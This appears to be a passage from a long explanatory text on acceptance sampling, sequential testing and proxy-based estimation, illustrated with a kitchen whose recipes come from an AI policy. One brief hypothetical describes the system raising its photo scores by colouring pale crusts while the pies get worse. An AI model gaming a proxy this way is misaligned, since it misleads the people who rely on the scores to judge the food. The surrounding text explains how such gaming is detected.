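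The method assumes that the measurements follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and extrapolates from the middle of the curve to its tail. This works for a seasoning machine with a little random variation, but fails if the machine salts 99 portions accurately and the hundredth twice, because measuring the 99 doesn't reveal the fault. The plan also requires far fewer units when the staff already know the standard deviation. To separate lots with 3% of units over the limit from lots with 8%, Suthersan and Balamurali need 26 units if the standard deviation is known and 62 if the inspectors have to estimate it from the sample.

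Taste scores are a poor fit because the taster's error makes them vary more than the quality of the portions does. If quality and the taster's error both have a standard deviation of 1 point, as in the earlier stew example, and 1% of portions fall below the acceptable score, 5% of the scores will fall below it. A plan that treats scores as quality would then reject most good lots. The staff can correct for this if they have a separate estimate of the taster's error, but they will need more tastings.

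### Tightened, reduced and skip-lot inspection

Chain sampling uses the record of past lots to judge the current one. The staff can also use that record to decide how strictly to inspect the next lot. Under a simple scheme in *Attribute Sampling Plans*, they test 20 units from every lot and normally allow one failure. After a rejected lot, they allow none until a lot passes.

If 2% of units are bad, the normal plan accepts 94% of lots and the strict plan accepts 67%. If 8% are bad, the normal plan accepts 52% and the strict plan 19%. Switching between the plans, without changing the number of tests, accepts 92% of lots in the long run when 2% of units are bad and 28% when 8% are bad. It therefore accepts almost as many good lots as the normal plan but only about half as many bad ones.

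The best-known scheme of this kind is ISO 2859-1, a descendant of the withdrawn US military standard. Its third edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), replaces one from 1999. The buyer and the producer first agree on an acceptance quality limit, which ISO explains as the highest average percentage of defective items they will tolerate. They then look up the sample size and allowed number of failures for their lot size.

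Inspection starts at the normal level. If too many lots fail, the inspectors move to tightened inspection, with a larger sample or fewer allowed failures. If quality doesn't recover, they stop accepting lots on the basis of samples. A good record allows reduced inspection. For lots of 1,201 to 3,200 units and a limit of 1.5%, the tables in the previous edition specify 125 tests at the normal and tightened levels and 50 at the reduced level.

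For lots of 151 to 280 units and a limit of 1%, the American version of the scheme tests 50 units under normal inspection and 80 under tightened inspection, allowing one failure in either case. Over long runs of constant quality, it accepts an average of 95% of lots with 0.5% bad units and 10% of lots with 2.85%. A fixed plan would need 233 tests per lot to match those rates, according to *Attribute Sampling Plans*. But if quality suddenly worsens to 2.85% bad units after a good run, the normal plan is still in force and accepts the first bad lot 58% of the time.

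The main addition in 2026 is skip-lot inspection, in which inspectors test only some lots, chosen at random, and release the others untested. A separate part of the ISO series already covered it, but the new edition builds it into the switching rules, so a producer can move to it from normal or reduced inspection. The new edition also adds guidance on which producers and products qualify. It drops the printed operating characteristic curves and explains how users can calculate their own. Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, adds that the switching rules also cover internal suppliers, which pass products from one process to another within a company.

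When testing destroys units, leaving a lot untested saves every unit the inspectors would have used up. After each day's cooking, the kitchen could decide at random whether to taste a familiar stew, with a 40% chance of tasting it, and serve all 100 portions on the other days. The drawback is that guests will be served any bad lot cooked on a day without tasting.

### When the process is a model

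ISO intends the standard for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process, and tells users with several processes to apply it to each separately. A model with fixed weights and settings, cooking the same recipe from the same kinds of ingredients, can meet that description. A model in training doesn't, and these schemes are slow to detect sudden changes such as an update. The staff should therefore start a new chain with each version of the policy and not carry over the right to reduced or skip-lot inspection.

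The inputs have to stay the same too. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses the rule of three to decide when developers have collected enough conversations between an AI agent and its users. If 150 conversations in a row contain no new kind of decision, then with 95% confidence fewer than 2% of future conversations will contain one. The count starts again when the mix of tasks changes. In the kitchen, switching from summer to winter vegetables could also restart the count, even if the model hasn't changed.

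The staff can therefore learn more about a policy the longer the developers leave it unchanged. If the staff taste ten portions of stew a day and find none bad, after six days they have 60 clean tastings, enough to say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of stew portions are bad under that policy. If the developers update the policy every night, the staff never have more than ten tastings of the current version, and can only say with the same confidence that fewer than 26% are bad. They could count tastings of earlier versions with less weight, but they would have to judge how much the updates changed the policy.

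The policy also writes new recipes, and when the staff test how often these are bad, the unit is a recipe. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of its recipes are bad, the staff need to test 59 different recipes and find none bad. At five new recipes a day, this takes 12 days, during which the policy must not be updated. One tasting per recipe may be enough if the fault is in the recipe itself and shows in every portion.

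Sampling schemes in industry also work partly through incentives. A supplier loses money on every rejected batch and saves on inspection when quality is good, so it has a reason to improve. Rejecting a batch of stew doesn't improve a model unless its developers use the result in training, and the next batch then comes from a different process.

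## Testing one unit at a time and stopping early

The plans described so far fix the number of tests for a lot before testing starts. If a plan calls for 132 tastings and allows three failures, but the first four portions are raw, the staff gain nothing by tasting the other 128. Sequential analysis is the branch of statistics in which testers use the results so far to decide whether to run another test.

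Sequential testing began with a complaint about wasted ammunition during the Second World War. The US Navy tested new ordnance by firing thousands of rounds, and Captain Garret Schuyler of its Bureau of Ordnance objected that an experienced officer could often see after a few hundred that a new design was plainly better or worse. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020) recounts that he wanted a rule, set in advance, for ending such a test early.

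Schuyler raised this with W. Allen Wallis, who directed a group of statisticians at Columbia University. According to Wallis's account, quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, he and the economist Milton Friedman made some progress, then handed the problem to the mathematician Abraham Wald, knowing they might get no credit. Wald's first hunch was that such tests would be less powerful than existing ones, but a day later he phoned to say that they were more powerful and that he knew how to construct them. The government kept the method secret for a time, and Wald published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

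### Wald's test

Suppose the kitchen cooks and freezes 5,000 portions of one curry. The staff want to accept the lot if 1% of the portions are bad and reject it if 5% are, with a producer's risk α of 5% and a consumer's risk β of 10%. The engineering site Accendo Reliability uses the same figures to explain the method.

After each tasting, the staff update the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if 5% of portions are bad, divided by their probability if 1% are. The ratio starts at 1. A bad portion multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or 5. A good portion multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The staff then compare it with two thresholds:

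- If the ratio is at least (1 − β)/α = 0.90/0.05 = 18, they reject the lot.
- If the ratio is at most β/(1 − α) = 0.10/0.95 = 0.105, they accept it.
- Otherwise they taste another portion.

The thresholds follow from the risks. Any series of results that ends in rejection is at least 18 times as probable for a bad lot as for a good one. The test rejects about 90% of bad lots, so it can reject at most about 90%/18, or 5%, of good ones. The same reasoning gives the lower threshold.

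After 55 good portions in a row, the ratio falls below 0.105 and the staff accept the lot. Each bad portion multiplies the ratio by 5, which postpones acceptance by 40 tastings. The staff can work out the whole plan beforehand.

| Bad portions found | Accept after | Reject if the latest bad portion came no later than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 tastings | – |
| 1 | 95 | – |
| 2 | 135 | the 9th tasting |
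| 3 | 175 | the 49th |
| 4 | 215 | the 90th |

To estimate the average number of tastings, Wald divided the average logarithm of the ratio at the end of the test by its average change per tasting. For a good lot, the logarithm ends near −2.25 in 95% of cases and near 2.89 in the rest, an average of −1.99. The logarithm falls by an average of 0.0247 per tasting, so the test takes about 81 tastings on average. The same calculation for a bad lot gives 58.

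These figures are a little optimistic. The formula assumes that the ratio stops exactly at a threshold, but a bad portion multiplies it by five and can carry it well past 18. Adding up the probabilities of every possible series of results gives averages of 85 tastings for good lots and 71 for bad ones. Because of the overshoot, the test also rejects only 2.9% of good lots. It accepts about 10% of bad ones, as intended.

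The smallest fixed plan that meets both risk limits takes 132 tastings and allows three bad portions. The staff can stop at the fourth bad portion without changing any verdict, so the fairest comparison is with this shortened version.

| Bad portions in the lot | Fixed plan, stopped at the fourth failure | Wald's test | Chance that Wald's test needs more than 132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 132 tastings | 55 tastings | 0% |
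| 1% | 131 on average | 85 on average | 18% |
| 2.5% | 115 | 118 | 34% |
| 5% | 77 | 71 | 12% |

Wald's test saves the most units when the food is good and none when the lot is of middling quality. For bad lots, nearly all the saving comes from stopping once the result is certain. ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2017) puts the largest saving at 85% of a fixed sample, for very good lots. Double sampling, in which inspectors take a second sample only if the first is inconclusive, saves at most 37%.

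The test also works for equipment. In an example from the US Defense Department's Reliability Analysis Center (RAC), testers run devices for 20 hours each to distinguish an average life of 200 hours from one of 100. With both risks at 12.8%, they accept the design after 20 survivors in a row. Three failures in a row are enough to reject it (RAC's text gives four, but its table of limits gives three).

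A daily lot of 100 portions is too small to distinguish 1% bad from 5% bad, since the test could use up the whole lot without reaching a verdict. The staff could settle for distinguishing 5% bad from 30% bad. With both risks at 10%, they would accept the lot after eight good portions in a row and reject it if two of the first six were bad.

### What early stopping costs

The number of tastings is now unpredictable, and occasionally large. ISO warns that long runs are most likely when the lot's quality lies between the good and bad levels, close to the slope of the decision lines (2.5% bad in this example). Its plans therefore set a maximum number of tests in advance and account for it when calculating the risks.

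Suppose the kitchen sets a limit of 175 tastings and rejects any lot still undecided by then. The producer's risk rises from 2.9% to 7%, while the consumer's risk falls slightly. If the kitchen accepts undecided lots instead, the consumer's risk rises from 10% to about 15%. The staff should choose between these two rules before they start, and they should have 175 portions to spare, though they will usually need far fewer. Wojton and colleagues note that a US military handbook on reliability testing similarly advises planners to budget for the longest allowed test.

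Testing one portion at a time also requires quick results. A taster gives a verdict in a minute, but if each portion needed a week in a laboratory, 85 tests in a row would take more than a year and a half, while testing all 132 portions at once would take a week. As a compromise, the kitchen could send ten portions at a time and decide after each group whether to send more. This may use a few more portions than testing one at a time, and the staff need thresholds designed for that schedule.

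Stopping early also makes it harder to draw a representative sample, particularly if a lot combines food from different sources. If the staff work through the freezer shelf by shelf, they may accept the lot before reaching the shelf that thawed. They should taste the portions in random order.

The results of a test that stops early are a poor estimate of the lot's quality, because the staff can stop when the sample looks bad. If a test ends with two bad portions in nine, the sample is 22% bad, though the lot may be only 5% bad.

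### Checking the results as they arrive

Stopping early is safe only under a rule designed for it. The usual mistake is to use a test meant for a fixed sample, check the results repeatedly and stop when they look convincing. The robot test described earlier was a mild case of this, because it was extended after an unwelcome failure.

Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a school district testing a reading app that has no effect. The district compares pupils who use the app with pupils who don't, and stops if the difference is significant at the 5% level on an ordinary statistical test. With one check at the end, the district wrongly finds a difference about 5% of the time. If it checks after every ten pupils per group, it wrongly finds one 19.5% of the time by the tenth check and 37.6% of the time by the hundredth.

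Repeating a whole test until it passes has the same effect. If a plan has a 10% consumer's risk and developers submit the same bad policy five times, with fresh tastings each time, the policy has a 41% chance of passing at least once.

Since the 2010s, statisticians have developed tests that stay valid however often people check the results. Many of these use e-values, which are easiest to understand as winnings from a bet. Suppose the staff want to show that fewer than 5% of the portions cooked under a fixed policy are bad. They start with an imaginary dollar and bet against the claim that 5% or more are bad. Each good portion multiplies their money by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each bad one multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If exactly 5% are bad, the bet is fair, because 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1. If more are bad, the staff lose money on average.

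A player in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The staff can therefore check after every portion and stop as soon as they have $20, with at most a 5% risk of a wrong conclusion. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, point out that Wald's test is of this kind if it has no threshold for accepting the starting hypothesis. The staff can also pause with $12 and resume from there the next week, provided the policy hasn't changed.

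With this flexibility, the staff need 73 good portions in a row to reach $20, compared with 59 under the zero-failure plan. But a bad portion doesn't end the test, because another 39 good ones will make up the loss. The zero-failure plan is the boldest bet of this type. It multiplies the money by 1/0.95 for each good portion, so the money reaches $20 after 59, and it loses everything on the first bad one.

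Patra and Jha found that the e-value method had a larger disadvantage when they simulated an app with a small real effect. With 200 pupils in each group, the method had detected the effect in 21% of simulated trials, compared with 52% for a test planned for exactly that number. By 1,000 pupils per group, the e-value method had detected it in 92%. If the kitchen knows exactly how many portions it will taste and won't look at the results before the end, it should use a fixed plan.

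A confidence sequence applies the same idea to estimates. It gives a range after every test, and with 95% probability all of the ranges contain the true value. One simple version spreads its bets evenly over every possible bad fraction. After ten good portions and no bad ones, it puts the bad fraction below 42%, and after 60 it puts it below 11%. The ordinary limits are 26% and 5%, but each is valid only if the staff chose that number of tastings in advance.

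### Comparing two policies

Roboticists already use such tests, because each trial on real hardware is slow and expensive. According to Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, researchers often evaluate a robot policy with only 10 to 60 trials. Their method compares a new policy with an old one in pairs of trials, each scored from 0 to 1. It starts with a stake of 1 and, after each pair, multiplies it by

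1 + ξ × (new score − old score),

where ξ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet and may depend only on earlier pairs. If the stake reaches 20, the researchers conclude that the new policy is better, with at most a 5% risk of being wrong when it isn't.

In the kitchen, a pair would be one portion of the new curry and one of the old. If the new curry scored 0.8 and the old one 0.6 every time, a ξ of 0.5 would increase the stake by 10% per pair, and the stake would reach 20 after 32 pairs. With a ξ of 1, it would reach 20 after 17 pairs, but it would shrink more whenever the old curry scored higher.

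On data from more than 4,500 hardware trials and 2,000 simulated ones, Snyder and colleagues needed up to 70% fewer trials than with fixed-size tests. They also needed up to 50% fewer than with the best sequential method for success-or-failure results, from *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025). Much of that second saving comes from giving partial credit, which distinguishes a robot that completes 90% of a task from one that never moves, where a success-or-failure test counts both as failures. Policies that perform almost equally well still take many trials to tell apart.

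When several policies are compared, each comparison is another chance to be wrong. *AnyRank* (2026) extends sequential testing to rankings by dividing the allowed risk among the comparisons and reallocating it as they are settled. A kitchen that tests five new curries against the old one must likewise divide its 5% risk among the five comparisons. If it allows 1% for each, the stake has to reach 100 instead of 20.

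### Finding a threshold with one answer per unit

Some tests measure how much a unit can withstand, such as how far a weight must fall to set off an explosive. Each sample shows only whether it explodes at a single height. Engineers can't reuse a sample that doesn't explode at a greater height, because the first blow may have changed it.

W. J. Dixon and A. M. Mood described an efficient way to do this, the up-and-down method, in *A Method for Obtaining and Analyzing Sensitivity Data* (1948). The tester chooses equally spaced levels and starts near the best guess of the level at which half the units respond. If a unit responds, the tester tries the next one a level lower, and if it doesn't, a level higher. This concentrates the tests around the level at which half the units respond, where each result is most informative.

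Suppose the kitchen staff want to know at what temperature their custard curdles. They heat each small pot to one temperature and then check it, starting at 80°C and moving in steps of 2°C.

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 80 | 82 | 84 | 82 | 80 | 82 | 84 | 82 | 84 | 82 |
| Curdled? | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

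To estimate the midpoint, the staff average the temperatures of the pots that gave the less common answer, then subtract half a step if that answer was yes or add half a step if it was no. Here there are five of each. The curdled pots average 83.2°C, and subtracting 1°C gives 82.2°C. The other five average 81.2°C, and adding 1°C gives the same result. If the curdling points of individual pots have a standard deviation of 2°C, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.9°C.

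Spreading ten pots evenly from 74°C to 92°C would have used most of them at temperatures where the answer was nearly certain. The method does need a step size roughly between half and twice the standard deviation. If the steps are too small, the test may use up all ten pots approaching the threshold, and if they are too large, it jumps back and forth across the threshold.

The main limitation is that people rarely need the midpoint. A cook wants a temperature at which hardly any custard curdles, and an explosives handler wants a height that almost never causes an explosion. If curdling points follow a normal distribution, 1% of pots curdle at 2.33 standard deviations below the midpoint. That is 77.5°C if the standard deviation is 2°C, but 72.9°C if it is 4°C. Ten trials are too few to tell which standard deviation is right, and, as with inspection by variables, the answer depends on the assumed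 shape of the curve. The method also deliberately makes about half the units fail. That would be unacceptable with patients, so trials of new drugs in people start at a low dose and raise it under stricter rules.

### Use in defence testing

Sequential analysis began in weapons testing, but Wojton and colleagues, who reviewed the literature for the Pentagon's testing office, concluded that the Defense Department had used it too little in recent years. They based this on published work and did not count test programmes. The exception was armour, where testers who want to know how likely a projectile is to pierce a plate routinely use each shot's result to choose the conditions for the next, much as in the up-and-down method.

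The obstacles they describe are mostly organisational. Planners fix the number of test runs, conditions and resources early, in documents that are hard to change. Scoring a run can take longer than the gap before the next one, and the parties may disagree about whether a run succeeded. Medical researchers face similar constraints but often use sequential designs. The US Food and Drug Administration provides guidance, and independent committees review the results as they arrive and recommend whether to continue.

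A kitchen would have the same problems on a smaller scale. If two tasters disagree about the 54th portion, the staff can't tell whether to stop at the 55th or continue to at least the 95th. They should settle what counts as a bad portion, and who decides, before the first tasting. The supervisor also has to set aside enough portions for a long run and let the staff serve the unused ones if the test ends early, because otherwise stopping early saves time but no food.

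## Judging by a proxy and checking it against real tests

Guests only get plates that nobody has tasted, however efficient the testing plan is. But the staff can judge every plate by a proxy and use their few tastings to check and correct the proxy.

### Kinds of proxy

Some makers destroy a cheap stand-in made alongside the product. A foundry can pour a small test bar from the same ladle as a casting and pull the bar apart to measure its strength. Drug makers use biological indicators, such as paper strips carrying about a million heat-resistant spores. A strip goes through the steriliser with the drugs, and a laboratory then tries to grow the spores. If none grow, the heat was probably enough to kill the weaker microbes likely to be in the drugs. The United States Pharmacopeia, the official US book of drug standards, covers the method in *Terminally Sterilized Pharmaceutical Products*,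 a 2015 chapter that it has since revised. A kitchen could bake a small tart beside each tray of large ones, but it would cook faster, so it would be a poor guide to whether the large ones are done.

Other makers rely on an instrument reading that leaves the unit intact. Near-infrared light can show how much active ingredient a tablet contains, because the ingredient absorbs some wavelengths more than others. To calibrate the instrument, chemists scan a set of tablets, dissolve the same tablets to measure their contents, and fit a formula that links the two results. They can then estimate the contents of other tablets from the scan alone. The scan will miss a fault that barely changes the absorbed light, such as a trace impurity.

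A record of how the units were made can also replace a test, as can a model that predicts the human verdict.

### When a process record is better than a test

For some sterile drugs, regulators prefer the record of the sterilisation process to a test of the product. Under parametric release, a maker can release a batch of drugs sterilised in their final, sealed containers without a sterility test if the cycle stayed within set limits. At most one container in a million may be non-sterile, and the usual test of 20 containers would detect contamination at that rate in about one batch in 50,000.

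The process record can support a much stronger conclusion because heat kills microbes at a predictable rate. Suppose a minute at 121°C kills 90% of a species, and each further minute kills 90% of the survivors. Containers that start with ten microbes have an average of one left after a minute and 0.000001 after seven minutes, which meets the target. The temperature varies during real cycles, so engineers convert each minute to its equivalent at 121.1°C. By the usual convention, a minute at 111.1°C counts as a tenth of a minute. The Pharmacopeia describes cycles equivalent to at least 12 minutes as overkill.

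Engineers don't observe the one-in-a-million rate directly but extrapolate to it from shortened cycles, in which some of the spores on the indicators survive. With a strip of a million spores, they can measure a survival rate that would otherwise require an enormous number of containers.

The maker needs advance approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The maker has to understand the sterilisation method well, measure the critical settings and show with indicators that the cycle kills enough microbes. Unless the cycle has a wide margin, it also has to monitor how many microbes are on the product before sterilisation. If a cycle misses one of its limits, the maker can't use a sterility test to justify releasing the batch.

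The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations* rules out parametric release for drugs that are not sterilised in their final containers. Makers of these drugs sterilise the ingredients first, then fill the containers in a clean room. A brief lapse during filling can contaminate the product, and the available measurements are too indirect to show the batch is sterile. The FDA therefore requires the sterility test, while acknowledging the test's limits.

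A kitchen can use the same reasoning for raw chicken. A temperature log from the coldest part of the oven is better evidence that 100 portions are safe than ten tastings. But no comparable law connects oven temperature to flavour.

### Predicting the human verdict

A model can learn to predict flavour from past tastings. In *Predicting and improving complex beer flavor through machine learning*, Schreurs, Piampongsant and colleagues (2024) measured 226 chemical properties of 250 Belgian beers. A trained panel of 16 people scored the beers for 50 attributes, and the researchers collected 180,000 reviews of them from the website RateBeer. They trained ten kinds of model on some of the beers and tested them on the rest.

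The best model explained 67% of the variation in reviewers' appreciation of the beers, but only 9% of the variation in the panel's. One likely reason is that the panel's scores were noisier. Each beer had about 720 reviews on average, so individual quirks mostly cancelled out, but they cancel out less with only 16 tasters. The two groups also had different preferences. Their appreciation scores correlated at only 0.29, and the reviewers' scores rose with price much more than the scores of the panel, which tasted blind. A kitchen that trained a proxy on online reviews might predict its reputation better than the taste of its food.

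Schreurs and colleagues also tested the model's predictions with real beer. They took a blond beer and a non-alcoholic one and added compounds that the model associated with high scores. Trained tasters preferred the altered versions.

However, the model's predictions level off at high concentrations when they should fall. Ethyl acetate smells fruity in small amounts and like nail polish in large ones. Commercial beers rarely contain too much of it, so the model had no examples of the harm. A system that used this model to search for better recipes would get no warning when it added too much.

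### Combining many predictions with a few tastings

A proxy that is wrong on average can still save tastings if the staff use some tastings to correct it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this, which gives valid results whatever model made the predictions. For averages, as Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, the formula is one that survey statisticians have used since the 1970s:

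estimate = average prediction for all units + average of (true label − prediction) for the tested units.

Suppose a model predicts the taste scores of 100 pies from photographs, and tasters eat ten pies chosen at random. The tasters' scores average 6.7, while the model's predictions for those ten average 7.2, which is half a point too high. Guests will eat only the other 90 pies, for which the predictions average 7.5. The staff subtract the half point and estimate that the guests' pies would average 7.0. From the tastings alone, they would have estimated 6.7, because the sample happened to include more of the worse-looking pies, and from the predictions alone, 7.5. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) warns against relying on an uncorrected average of predictions, because the model may be biased.

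The precision of the estimate depends on how much the model's errors vary. If they have a standard deviation of s, and the staff taste n of N pies, the estimate for the untasted pies has a standard error of

s × √(1/n + 1/(N − n)).

For the average of the whole lot, including the pies the tasters ate, Mozer gives the variance as (1 − n/N) × s²/n.

Suppose the standard deviation is 1 point for the tasters' scores and 0.8 for the predictions, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The prediction errors then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.64 − 1.28), or 0.6, and the standard error for the 90 untasted pies is 0.2 points, compared with 0.33 without the predictions. To get it down to 0.2 by tasting alone, the staff would have to eat 50 of the 100 pies.

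*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule for cases with far more predictions than tests. If the correlation between predictions and test results is ρ, using the predictions multiplies the number of tests needed by 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.8, 36 tests are enough where 100 would otherwise be needed.

The rule assumes that the staff multiply the predictions by the best weight before putting them into the formula. With many predictions, the best weight is the covariance of the predictions and the true labels, divided by the variance of the predictions. In the pie example, it is 1. If the predictions varied as much as the scores do, with the same correlation, the best weight would be 0.8. Without weighting the predictions, the staff would then need 40 tests instead of 36.

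Errors in the true labels also limit the saving. In the earlier stew example, quality and the taster's error both had a standard deviation of 1 point. Even a proxy that measured quality perfectly would have only a 0.71 correlation with a taster's scores, so it could at most halve the number of tastings.

The correlation also has to hold among the units the staff want to judge. A model that can tell a good stout from a bad lager may be useless for comparing two bottles of the same stout. A model that uses only the recipe makes the same prediction for all 100 pies in the lot, so it can't reduce the number of tastings needed to judge them.

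Such a model can still help the staff judge the policy, because the system can write 1,000 recipes and the model can predict their scores before anyone cooks them. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with the tasters' scores, the staff can cook and taste 39 of those recipes and estimate the policy's average as precisely as they could from 100 without predictions. At five recipes a day, this takes eight days instead of 20. The staff have to choose the 39 at random, not for their merits, as the AI-generated burgers described earlier were.

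### When predictions don't help

A weak proxy can make the estimate worse. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), this happens with unweighted predictions if their variance is more than twice their covariance with the true labels. If the predictions and labels have equal variance, any correlation below 0.5 makes the estimate worse.

Weighting should prevent this, but the staff have to estimate the weight, and a few tastings may give a bad estimate. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated when the weighted method does better than ignoring the predictions. For normally distributed data and a very large number of predictions, the correlation has to exceed 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of tests. The last column of the table uses that formula.

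| Correlation | Tests that do the work of 100, with the best weight | Fewest tests at which an estimated weight helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99 | 103 |
| 0.3 | 91 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 36 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 4 |

The beer model's predictions of the panel's appreciation would be in the second row, so a kitchen with ten tastings would do better without a proxy of that quality. Mani and colleagues also found that using the same tests both to choose the weight and to calculate the margin of error tends to make the margin too narrow. The staff can avoid both problems by setting the weight from earlier lots. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, so a poor choice only makes it less precise.

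The staff also shouldn't use the same tastings to train a model and to correct it. The model's errors on those pies will be smaller than on the others, so the correction will be too small. Song and colleagues found that this mistake made the margins of error too narrow when they used predicted house prices. The staff can instead train the model on earlier days' tastings, or divide the tastings into groups and predict each group's scores with a model trained on the other groups.

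Each recipe needs its own correction. Suppose the model overrates a new curry by half a point and is right on average about the old one. If the staff apply one average correction to both, the new curry's advantage will look half a point larger than it is. Mozer shows that extra tastings do not reduce this bias.

Predictions also save fewer tastings when the staff want to know how common a rare fault is. Suppose 5% of portions are bad, and a camera flags 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. The camera judges 94% of portions correctly, but the formulas in Chen and colleagues give a correlation with the true verdict of only 0.58. The staff would still need 67 tastings to estimate the fault rate as precisely as they could with 100 tastings and no camera.

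### When the proxy improves and the outcome gets worse

The correction works because it uses true labels from the lot in question. Real tests are still needed when a proxy has a long record of predicting the outcome, because a treatment can improve the proxy and make the outcome worse. The best-known example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST).

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are at higher risk of sudden death. This suggested that drugs that suppress the extra beats might save lives. One of them, flecainide, had been on the US market since 1985 for a different rhythm disorder. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to find out whether suppressing the beats prevented deaths, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

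The investigators first gave patients one or more of three drugs and monitored their heartbeats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), a drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and the investigators then randomly assigned those patients to a drug or a placebo. The proxy, fewer extra beats, had therefore already improved in every patient they compared. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients assigned to flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial, and a follow-up trial of the third drug also ended early because of higher mortality.

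*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses a case like this to illustrate the surrogate paradox. A surrogate is a proxy for a medical outcome, and the paradox occurs when a treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome. In CAST, the drugs could also provoke dangerous heart rhythms, a risk that the count of extra beats did not capture. The result applies most directly to people like those in the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have extended it too far, to heart conditions that CAST did not study.

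The same thing could happen with pies. Suppose pies with browner crusts have tasted better in the past because a brown crust meant the pie had baked for long enough. If the system starts brushing pale crusts with caramel colouring, the photo scores will rise while the pies get worse. The past correlation was real, but it came from pies that had browned in the oven. Tasting a few of the new pies at random would reveal the problem, because they would taste much worse than predicted.

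### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition of a good surrogate. As Weir and Taylor (2022) explain in *Informed decision-making*, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* sets out the conditions. The treatment has to affect both the surrogate and the outcome, and the outcome has to depend on the surrogate. The fourth condition is the most demanding. If T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, then

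P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

In other words, once people know the surrogate, they learn nothing more about the outcome by also knowing the treatment. For the pies, the treatment Z is the version of the policy. Two pies with the same photo score should have the same chance of tasting good, whether the old or the new version baked them. The caramel colouring breaks this condition, because a brown pie from the new version is more likely to be underbaked.

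*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard. A surrogate that captured 90% of a treatment's effect would fail it. To check the condition, researchers need true outcomes with and without the treatment, so they have to run the trial that the surrogate was supposed to replace. Even then, a small trial may fail to detect a difference that exists.

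*Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that data can meet the criterion without a causal link between the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome, because something else may influence both. A surrogate may also work for one treatment and fail for another. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice.

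Statisticians now often combine many trials and measure how strongly a surrogate is related to the outcome. Weir and Taylor distinguish the relationship among patients, where those with better surrogate results do better, from the relationship among trials, where treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the outcome. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, the relationship is usually strong among patients but less often strong among trials.

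For the kitchen, each update to the policy is like a new treatment. After every update, the staff could record the changes in the average photo score and the average tasting score. These pairs of changes are better evidence about the next update than a high correlation among individual pies, but each update adds only one pair.

A single disagreement between proxy and outcome is weak evidence against the proxy. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated cancer screening trials in which the surrogate was valid. On average, the trials had a 76% chance of detecting an effect on the surrogate but only a 37% chance of detecting one on deaths. Likewise, if an update raises the photo scores and ten tastings show no clear improvement, the staff may need more tastings. CAST was stronger evidence against its proxy because deaths clearly increased.

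### Rechecking the proxy

The staff should recalibrate after any change to the policy, the ingredients, the camera or the model that makes the predictions. Similarly, makers who use parametric release have to assess every change to the sterilising equipment, and revalidate the process if the change significantly affects a critical setting.

Mozer warns that companies often update their language models without notice, so the predictions for tested and untested units may come from different versions. The staff should therefore record the model's version and keep the photographs. If the model changes but the pies don't, the staff can have the new version score the old photographs and use the earlier tastings to help calibrate it.

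Between changes, a few random tastings a day will reveal most serious drift. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 points and the staff taste five pies a day. They could investigate whenever the average error is more than three standard errors from its usual value, which would give a false alarm about once in 370 checks. The limit is 0.8 points for one day's tastings and 0.4 for the last four days' 20 tastings. If the predictions suddenly become half a point too high, one day's tastings have a 13% chance of exceeding the limit, while four full days' tastings have a 77% chance. A two-point error would almost certainly exceed the limit on the first day.

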